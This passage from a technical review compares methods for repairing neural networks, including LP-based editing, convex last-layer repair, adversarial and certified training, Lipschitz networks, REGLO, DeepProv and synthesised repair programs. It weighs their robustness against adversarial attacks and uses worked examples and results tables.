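Training followed by an LP can also make a network obey physical laws. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) trained a network to predict the movement of a rising plume in the Earth's mantle. The predicted flow should conserve mass, and no material should cross the boundary of the simulated area. After ordinary training, the network met both conditions only approximately.

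They then used PREPARED, their tool for parametric linear relaxation, to enforce the two conditions on every weighted average of the training inputs. For comparison, they used APRNN to enforce the conditions on the training inputs only. The table gives the errors on separate test data.

| Method | Prediction error | Mass conservation error | Boundary error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 0.26% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.59 | 395 s |
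| Training, then APRNN | 0.50% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 s |
| Training, then PREPARED | 0.50% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 684 s |

PREPARED reduced the mass conservation error to the level in the simulation data. The prediction error nearly doubled, but half a per cent may be acceptable in exchange for conserving mass. Training with DL2's penalty did worse than ordinary training, with a prediction error of 1.59% and a mass conservation error ten times as large.

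Other specifications limit how steeply the output may change with the input. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) enforce these limits with a method called ProGrad. The "gradient" in the title is the slope of the output with respect to the input, whereas training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

In the small network from the introduction, for example, the second and third hidden units are on at the input 4, so the slope there is −0.5w₂ + w₃, which is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Suppose the specification requires a slope of at least 0.1. Like APRNN, ProGrad adds constraints that keep every unit in its current state, so the slope is linear in the first-layer weights and an LP can adjust it. The smallest change raises w₃ from 0.5 to 0.6. This also raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, but another constraint in the LP could prevent that.

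Tao and Thakur used ProGrad after training a network to approximate the function sin x − x cos x for x between 0 and 3π. The slope of this function is x sin x, so it always lies between −x and x. Although the training loss penalised errors in the slope, the trained network's slope fell outside these limits on 4.3% of the inputs. ProGrad removed all the violations in ten seconds.

It also reduced the mean squared error of the slope from 0.00425 to 0.00011 and of the output from 0.00174 to 0.000015. The LP's objective included both errors, so much of this improvement probably came from fitting the function better, and longer training might have achieved some of it. ProGrad guarantees that the slope stays within its limits only at the training points, so the slope could still violate them between those points.

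Tao and Thakur also used the method without a training phase, to control the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier's answer. They required the heat maps for 1,000 noisy images to match those for the clean versions within a small tolerance. ProGrad met all of these constraints on ResNet152 and left its accuracy at 77.4%, down from 78.3%. Three fine-tuning methods met at most 34% of them, with accuracies between 73.3% and 76.6%. But ProGrad took almost four hours, and a classifier can still mislabel an image whose heat map is correct.

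### Repair after imitation learning

In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) also train first and repair afterwards, but they replace the convex solver with more gradient descent. Their method, SARP, trains a controller to imitate an expert, then uses a second network to predict the consequences of the controller's actions, such as whether the robot will hit something. The repair problem is not convex, because the repair may change several layers and the constraints apply to the second network's predictions.

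SARP minimises

‖π_θ − π_IL‖² + Σ_c λ_c g_c + (μ/2) Σ_c g_c²

where π_IL is the controller after imitation learning and π_θ is the repaired one. Each g_c measures the violation of one constraint and is zero when the controller meets it. If violations remain after a round of gradient descent, SARP increases λ in proportion to them and multiplies μ by a fixed factor, 1.5 in the navigation experiment. SpecRepair raises its penalty weights in a similar way.

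The loop stops when the controller passes a safety check on every training sample. This guarantees only that the second network predicts no violation in the recorded situations. The controller could still be unsafe in new situations, or in recorded ones if the prediction is wrong. Majd and colleagues suggest checking whole regions with a verification tool and adding any violations it finds to the data.

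On a robot navigating a simulated hospital, SARP raised the share of trips that reached their goal from 68.7% to 98.1% and the share of safe samples from 74.4% to 97.8%. Without the λ terms, the shares rose to only 89.8% and 92.7%.

SARP was compared with two safety-aware reinforcement learning methods that started from the same imitation-trained controller. After three hours of training, about as long as SARP needed to collect data for its collision predictor, these methods reached the goal on at most 78.2% of trips. After 18 to 30 hours, they reached it on 90% to 97% of trips, and more than 99% of their samples were safe. SARP was therefore much faster, but the longer reinforcement learning runs produced slightly safer behaviour.

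Majd and colleagues also repaired the controller of a robotic lower-leg prosthesis. The constraints limited how quickly its commands could change and how much pressure it put on the foot. A model predicted this pressure, because measuring it in real time would require many sensors. The repair therefore does not guarantee that the pressure will stay within the limit for a wearer whose walking differs from the recorded data or for whom the model is inaccurate.

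### When one method is enough

PRoViT's other experiments give less support for combining the two methods. When Nawas and colleagues reduced the transformers to 50 labels, the LP alone beat the combination on both drawdown and generalisation in four of ten cases. With 2,000 repair images on ViT-L/32, for example, the LP had a drawdown of 0.04 points and a generalisation of 7.95, compared with 1.12 and 5.93 for the combination.

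Fine-tuning alone can be the better choice when the repair set contains many labels. In one experiment, Nawas and colleagues repaired ViT-L/32 on five foggy images for each of 400 labels.

| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced LP | 0.12 | 5.43 | 42 hours |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 5.71 | 11.49 | 53 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, then LP | 5.30 | 11.38 | 31 hours |

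Every method corrected all 2,000 repair images. Adding the LP to fine-tuning took 31 hours and reduced drawdown by only 0.4 points. The LP alone took longer, but it preserved the original network far better.

For specifications over whole regions, PREPARED often needs no training phase. Tao and Thakur tested it on 423 problems from the 2022 verification competition, each with one violated property and a ten-minute limit. PREPARED solved all of them, each within 45 seconds. A loop that repeatedly trained with DL2, and ran a verifier whenever no counterexample turned up, solved 185. The same loop with APRNN in place of training solved 117. But the benchmarks include no data for measuring accuracy, and the LP could change each parameter by up to 10, so some of the repaired networks may have become useless.

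Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to make a CIFAR-10 classifier locally robust around 50 foggy images. The repair reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 79.2% to 75.3%, and the repaired classifier correctly classified 189 of 200 versions of the same images with different amounts of fog. Two certified training methods, each in a loop with a verifier, got 197 and 200 of these right but reduced ordinary accuracy to about 57%. A short phase of certified training followed by PREPARED might generalise almost as well while losing less ordinary accuracy, but Tao and Thakur did not test this combination. Nawas and colleagues did not try the LP after fine-tuning more than the last layer. That experiment could show whether a transformer's earlier layers can help a repair generalise.

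## Robustness to adversarial examples after repair

"More robust after repair" can mean three things. The repaired network may be correct on the adversarial examples in its repair set. It may also be correct on other adversarial examples made against the original network. Or it may withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker makes new examples against the repaired network. Only this third kind of robustness protects a network from an attacker who can examine or query it after the repair.

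A linear classifier with three features shows how these can come apart. It has two labels, A and B, and A's lead over B is

2v₁ − v₂ − 0.1v₃

An input with features (1, 0.8, 1.5) belongs to A, which leads by 1.05. Suppose an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.5. The best attack lowers v₁ and raises the other two, which gives (0.5, 1.3, 2) and a lead of −0.5. The smallest ℓ₁ repair that gives A a lead of 0.1 at this point changes only the third weight, from −0.1 to 0.2, because v₃ is the largest feature. But increasing v₃ now raises A's lead, so the attacker lowers it. At (0.5, 1.3, 1), A's lead is −0.1 and the attack succeeds again.

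Repairing both points together works here. The LP sets the third weight to 0 and the second to about −0.69, and A then leads by at least 0.1 everywhere the attacker can reach. The counterexample-guided loop ends after two rounds for this one input, but an attacker on a real classifier can change thousands of pixels and choose any image.

### The hybrid-network experiment

Guidotti and Leofante (2019), in *Repair of Convolutional Neural Networks using Convex Optimization*, tested a convex repair against old and new attacks. They started with two convolutional networks, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. The early layers of such a network detect small patterns across the image. Dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, then turn the results into scores.

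Guidotti and Leofante kept the network's early layers and replaced the dense ones with a linear support vector machine (SVM). The SVM computes one linear score per label, and training places the boundary between each label and the rest as far as possible from the nearest examples. Because the hybrid network has a single linear layer on top of frozen features, repairing it is a convex problem.

Replacing the dense layers with a linear SVM removed most of the unknowns from the repair problem. The dense layers of the MNIST network had 405,510 parameters, whereas the SVM has about 8,000 weights, for 800 features and ten labels. In the CIFAR-10 network, 40,960 weights replaced about 4.7 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 97.12% to 98.72% on MNIST and from 85.4% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10. A nonlinear SVM was about as accurate (98.86% and 85.51%), but Guidotti and Leofante did not use it in the repair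 because it would have required a nonlinear solver.

For one adversarial example with features x, the repair problem is

minimise Σᵢⱼ |γᵢⱼ| + Σᵢ δᵢ

subject to yᵢ − δᵢ ≤ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ) xⱼ ≤ yᵢ + δᵢ and δᵢ ≥ 0 for every label i

Here wᵢⱼ are the old weights, γᵢⱼ are the changes to them, and yᵢ is the correct score for label i. The slack δᵢ lets the network's score differ from yᵢ, so the repaired network may still misclassify the example.

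With a single example, we can work out what the solver will do. Changing the weight on the largest feature again adds the least to the objective for a given change in score. If that feature exceeds 1, changing its weight adds less than using slack, and one change per label brings every score to its target. If all the features are below 1, slack adds less, and the optimal repair changes nothing. There is therefore always an optimal solution that changes at most ten of the 8,000 weights, which provides very little protection against an attacker.

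The CIFAR-10 problem had 40,960 variables, too many for the solver. Guidotti and Leofante therefore compared each feature's values on ordinary and adversarial images, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired samples. They kept only the features with a p-value below 0.1, which left fewer than 6,000 variables. The repair is closely fitted to the old attack as a result, because it can change only the weights of features that the attack disturbed.

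FGSM attacks on the networks changed each pixel by 0.025 to 0.15 on MNIST and by 0.001 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the hybrids were generally easier to fool than the original networks.

After repair with one adversarial example, the MNIST hybrid correctly classified at least 20% of the adversarial images it had previously misclassified. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was small. When Guidotti and Leofante ran new attacks on the repaired hybrids, the attacks still worked, and the original networks with their dense layers remained more robust.

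The unrepaired hybrids were also fairly robust to the adversarial examples made against the repaired ones. Guidotti and Leofante suggest that the two sets of adversarial examples belong to different categories. A simpler explanation is that the repair moved the weak spots without removing them, as in the three-feature example.

FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack would probably have made the repaired hybrids look worse. Guidotti and Leofante point out that real-world opponents may be less flexible than artificial ones, in which case resistance to known attacks would still be useful. The experiment cannot show that retraining is better than convex repair, because nobody trained the same hybrids further on the same adversarial example for comparison.

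### What frozen features rule out

A more basic limit of last-layer repair is that it doesn't change the feature vectors an attacker can reach from each image. If small pixel changes can give a 3 and an 8 the same feature vector, no choice of last-layer weights can classify both altered images correctly. The more the frozen layers amplify small changes, the more often such overlaps occur.

If a solution exists, worst-case constraints for whole regions would prevent a new attack from succeeding on any image in the repair set. However, local robustness around 50 training images does not imply robustness around a new image. Repairs generalise more easily to natural corruptions. PRoViT's repairs carried over to new foggy images because fog, unlike an attack, is not chosen to exploit the repaired network's remaining mistakes.

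### Measuring adversarial training

Adversarial training avoids both problems in principle, since it attacks the current network at every step and can change every layer. Researchers usually measure the finished network's robustness with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, uses the network's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models and found that earlier evaluations had overestimated their robustness, often by more than ten percentage points.

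The choice of attack also matters during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples with different perturbation sizes, given as fractions of the full brightness range (8/255 is about 3%).

| Largest pixel change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
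| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |

At 8/255, the network had learned to resist a single gradient step but not stronger attacks, and its clean accuracy did not reveal this. Retraining on examples from a weak attack can therefore fail as completely as a convex repair of one point. A modified form of FGSM training avoided the collapse and reached 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same network scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD, so even a fresh multi-step attack can overstate robustness by nearly nine points.

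With better attacks, adversarial training produces substantial, repeatable gains. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones to measure how much this lowers clean accuracy. The table gives averages for three of the four test settings. The last column compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

| Images and largest pixel change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
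|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which was 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% under AutoAttack, which changed its answer from right to wrong on about 18% of the images by making changes that are hard to see.

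These figures are for networks trained for robustness from the start or for a long time. They indicate what the method can achieve, but a typical repair, which retrains the network briefly on a few hundred failures, may achieve much less.

### Certified training

Unlike AutoAttack, a verifier can prove that a stronger attack would fail, but it rarely succeeds on networks from ordinary adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows the size of the gap between robustness measured by attacks and robustness a verifier can prove, and how training can narrow it.

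The training loss uses two estimates of the correct label's lead over each rival. One is the lead under a PGD attack, which may be too optimistic. The other is a lower bound from interval arithmetic, which is usually too pessimistic. Training uses a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α) · (lead under attack) + α · (lower bound)

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting α = 1 trains the network on the bounds alone. Values in between make the network easier to verify and lose less accuracy than training on the bounds alone. For example, if the lead is 2 under attack, the bound is −4 and α is 0.1, the loss uses a lead of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4.

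De Palma adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network (the student) learns to reproduce the teacher's features as well as to classify the images. After training, a verifier runs for up to 600 seconds on each image. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The last column covers only the first 500 test images because verifying the teachers took so much computation.

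| Network | Largest pixel change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Provably correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The teachers are more accurate than the students on clean images and under attack, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them in the time allowed. The students' clean accuracy is about 7 points lower at 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255. Results on larger problems are much weaker. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the students averaged 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% provable accuracy, even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255.

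Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results. This suggests that robustness depends heavily on what the earlier layers compute, which fits the argument about frozen features.

Another approach builds the robustness guarantee into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If the correct label's score leads the next-highest score by m, and this lead has Lipschitz constant K, no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the label. With m = 0.6 and K = 2, for example, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.3. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, checking an image then takes only one run of the network.

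Most networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is usually unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is usually too high to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with matrices that rotate or reflect a feature vector without stretching it. It replaces convolutions with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions, which also leave distances unchanged.

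LipNeXt scales to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. It improves provable accuracy over earlier networks by up to 8% for image changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1. This length measures the change across the whole image, so the result is not comparable with the per-pixel limits above. For example, changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The method needs a special architecture and training from scratch, so it replaces a faulty network instead of repairing it.

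### Repairing global robustness

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *REGLO*, bring a provable form of robustness to networks that already exist. Their specification, global robustness, covers a whole region X of inputs rather than the surroundings of a few chosen images. For every x in X and every permitted change Δx, it requires

‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the change in the output, not in the pixels. One version of the property allows any small input change Δx. Another allows changes only to a sensitive attribute such as age, which makes the property a fairness rule.

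REGLO relies on a simple fact about slopes. If the output changes by more than ε when the input moves a distance of at most δ, the slope somewhere between the two inputs must exceed ε/δ. A ReLU network has one slope per linear region, so the search for pairs of inputs that break the rule becomes a search for steep regions. The method works as follows:

1. Find steep regions with a mixed-integer programme, or by random sampling if the network is too large.
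2. For each region, compute linear bounds on Δz, the change in the last hidden layer's output that a permitted Δx can cause.
3. Find the smallest change Δθ to the last layer's weights θ for which ‖(θ + Δθ)Δz‖ ≤ ε for every Δz within the bounds.
4. Search again, since the new weights may have made other regions steep, and repeat with the old and new regions together.

Step 3 is a robust convex problem, like the worst-case constraints for whole regions, and it becomes a linear program for the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms. For example, if an attacker can shift a hidden value by up to 0.1 and the output may change by at most 0.2, a single weight of 5 on that value has to fall to 2.

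Changing only the last layer can always achieve this kind of robustness, because setting all of that layer's weights to zero makes the output constant, though this may mean losing all accuracy. It also does not change the network's linear regions. There are finitely many of them, so the full loop terminates and the repaired network provably satisfies the specification.

In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues sampled steep areas at random and repaired 30 of them, instead of running the full loop. The table gives their results for one class of sign in a convolutional traffic-sign classifier. An input change of size 1/255 was supposed to change the output by at most 0.5. The region X contained images in which every pixel lay between the 30th and 70th percentiles for that class.

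| Network | Accuracy | Sampled inputs with a violation (PGD) | Largest output change found | Provable limit on the change | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 100% | 5.6 | 232.3 | 164 s |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuning | 96.5% | 100% | 3.8 | 229.5 | 402 s |
| Ordinary, then REGLO | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2 | 7.6 | 1,080 s |
| Adversarial training | 91.5% | 94.4% | 0.7 | 59.4 | 2,787 s |
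| Adversarial, then fine-tuning | 85.9% | 18.7% | 0.4 | 58.7 | 3,017 s |
| Adversarial, then REGLO | 86.5% | 0.0% | 0.08 | 9.2 | 3,400 s |

REGLO clearly limited the output change best, and it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.7 points. For two other classes, accuracy fell by 7.2 and 2.1 points. But the provable limit of 7.6 is far above the permitted 0.5, so the table does not prove that the specification holds across X.

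This test also doesn't measure how often an attacker can change the label. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by 0.01 would make every output change a hundred times smaller without changing any image's label, under attack or not. Some of REGLO's improvement may likewise be a reduction in output changes that doesn't make labels harder to change. Adversarial training instead aims to keep the correct label's score highest, and the scores can otherwise vary.

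In the fairness experiment, a network that predicted credit risk was not supposed to change its output by more than 0.01 when only the applicant's age changed. Before repair, PGD found violations for 75.5% of the sampled inputs. REGLO reduced this rate to 0.0% and lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%. Fine-tuning reduced the rate to 57.4% and lowered accuracy to 68.3%. However, the largest change PGD found after REGLO's repair was 0.028, so at least one violation remained.

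On three small security datasets with between 7 and 25 input features, REGLO produced networks that satisfied their specifications. VGRP, which trains robust classifiers from scratch, did so on two of them and timed out after 24 hours on the third. Both methods were about 98% accurate at detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining, but REGLO took 3 seconds and VGRP took 139 minutes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that neither REGLO's bounds nor its search for steep regions scales to large networks.

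### DeepProv

Some recent repair methods give up the guarantee and aim for higher accuracy under attack on larger networks. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and changes the outputs of selected units. It records each unit's output on ordinary and adversarial inputs, then trains a second network to tell the two kinds of record apart. The units that most influence this second network's output are candidates for repair. If a candidate is active only on adversarial inputs, DeepProv sets its output to zero. For other candidates, it replaces unusual outputs with a typical value from ordinary inputs. It keeps a change if the gain on adversarial inputs exceeds the loss on ordinary ones.

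On a small MNIST network, a DeepProv repair based on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 74.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. On a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, the corresponding repair raised accuracy under PGD from 3.1% to 63.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 84.7%. The CIFAR-10 repair needed an additional detector, so that DeepProv changed the network's behaviour only on inputs flagged as adversarial. Finding the repairs took 2 to 1,400 minutes, with an average of 400.

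Ben Hmida and colleagues do not report recomputing the attacks against the repaired networks. Their results are therefore evidence of resistance only to attacks computed before the repair. An attacker who knew about the replaced outputs and the detector might be far more successful.

Their own tests show that a network repaired against one attack can remain vulnerable to others. When they repaired the MNIST network on examples from one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, accuracy under that attack rose from 40.6% to 62.8%, but the same repaired network classified only 6.2% of images correctly under ordinary PGD. A ResNet-18 repaired on PGD examples had 9.1% accuracy under SIT, an attack that transforms blocks of the image. Accuracy under the strongest available attack can therefore be no higher than 6.2% for the repaired MNIST network and 9.1% for the repaired ResNet-18.

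DeepProv also improved networks that had already been adversarially trained. For ResNet-18, accuracy under FGSM rose from 34.7% to 55.7%. The limit on how much each pixel could change in these experiments could be as high as 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these percentages can't be compared with the AutoAttack results above.

### Synthesised repair programs

In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) ran their attacks on the defended networks. Their method, DefEnSyn, inserts a program of up to ten short instructions just before the last layer. The program is meant to overwrite features that the attack disturbs with others that it affects less. One program for a CIFAR-10 classifier replaces feature 3 with feature 100 plus 3.267, feature 136 with feature 2 divided by feature 51, and feature 121 with the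 constant −3.761.

There are too many possible programs to test them all, so DefEnSyn samples a million of each length, starting with programs of one instruction. It scores each program by its accuracy on 750 ordinary images and their adversarial versions, and gradually shifts its sampling towards features that appear in good programs. Because the earlier layers are frozen, it can compute the features once and then test each program by running only the last layer. It keeps the best 30 programs that each replace a different set of features, and the finished network picks one at random for every input.

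The table compares this with adversarial training on two ImageNet classifiers with 22 million parameters each. The attack was Square, with pixel changes of up to 4/255.

| Classifier | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Square | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 79.7% | 7.7% | – |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial training | 66.1% | 52.0% | 49.4 h |
| ConvNeXt | Repair programs | 79.5% | 77.4% | 1.0 h |
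| DeiT | None | 79.2% | 5.0% | – |
| DeiT | Adversarial training | 67.2% | 54.4% | 45.2 h |
| DeiT | Repair programs | 78.8% | 76.4% | 0.9 h |

These numbers are impressive, but the robustness comes largely from the random choice. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used only the best program, accuracy under the Square attack did not rise. They explain that the attacker can query the network repeatedly and adapt to a fixed program. Guidotti and Leofante found the same failure with a fixed last layer.

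Square tries random changes to the image and keeps those that make the scores worse for the correct label. If each query runs a different program, the scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the image, so the attack often keeps the wrong changes. A control experiment with completely random programs supports this explanation. Without synthesis to keep it high, clean accuracy fell to 27.1%, but the attack reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 26.2%.

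An attacker could counter the randomness by sending each image many times and averaging the scores. An attacker with access to the weights could compute gradients through all 30 programs. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen consider only attackers who can query the network, and report no tests in which the attacker has access to its internals. The evidence for repair programs therefore doesn't yet include AutoAttack's gradient attacks, which researchers have used many times to test adversarial training.

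By contrast, a fixed repair can work well when the failures stay the same. In the backdoor experiment, the trigger was always a white square in the corner of the image, so no attacker was adapting to the repair. A single program raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 15.9% to 43.1%, while choosing randomly among 30 programs raised it to only 34.2%.

### How the approaches compare

The table summarises the evidence on each approach. "Fresh" means that the attacks ran on the finished network.

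| Approach | What is guaranteed | Attacks in the tests | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer point repair by Guidotti and Leofante | Nothing, because of the slack | Old and fresh FGSM | Shown only as a graph | CIFAR-10 hybrid with 4,096 features |
| Adversarial training, as measured by Bunzel | Nothing | Fresh AutoAttack | 7.6 on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet | Large ImageNet classifiers |
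| Certified training by De Palma | The label, for every image the verifier can prove | Any within the pixel limit | 6.7 at 2/255 and 23.0 at 8/255, compared with adversarial training | Seven-layer convolutional network |
| Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues | The label, within a distance computed for each image | Any within that distance | No direct comparison with an ordinary network | 1–2 billion parameters |
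| REGLO by Fu and colleagues | A limit on output changes, in the repaired areas or, after the full loop, everywhere in X | Fresh PGD | 0.7 to 7.2 on traffic signs | Moderate-sized convolutional network |
| DeepProv by Ben Hmida and colleagues | Nothing | Six attacks, with no report of fresh ones | Up to 3.5 on ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Repair programs by Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen | Nothing | Fresh, but only through queries | Up to 1.3 on ImageNet | 22 million parameters |

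The rows differ in their networks, pixel limits and attacks, so the table cannot be used to rank the approaches. None of these experiments repairs one classifier by both convex repair and retraining on the same adversarial examples and then runs AutoAttack on both results, which would be the most useful comparison for choosing between the two methods. REGLO's experiments come closest, but they measure changes in the output instead of wrong labels. DefEnSyn's experiments compare a repair with adversarial training under a single query-based attack.

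A fair comparison would repair the same ordinary classifier with each method, using the same repair images and computing time. The methods would include convex repair of single points, convex repair with worst-case constraints over whole boxes, and fine-tuning with fresh attacks at every step. AutoAttack and a verifier would then test all the repaired networks on new images. On present evidence, adversarial training is the better choice against an attacker who can adapt, because its gains have survived strong attacks on unseen images, while those of convex point repair have not survived even a fresh FGSM attack.
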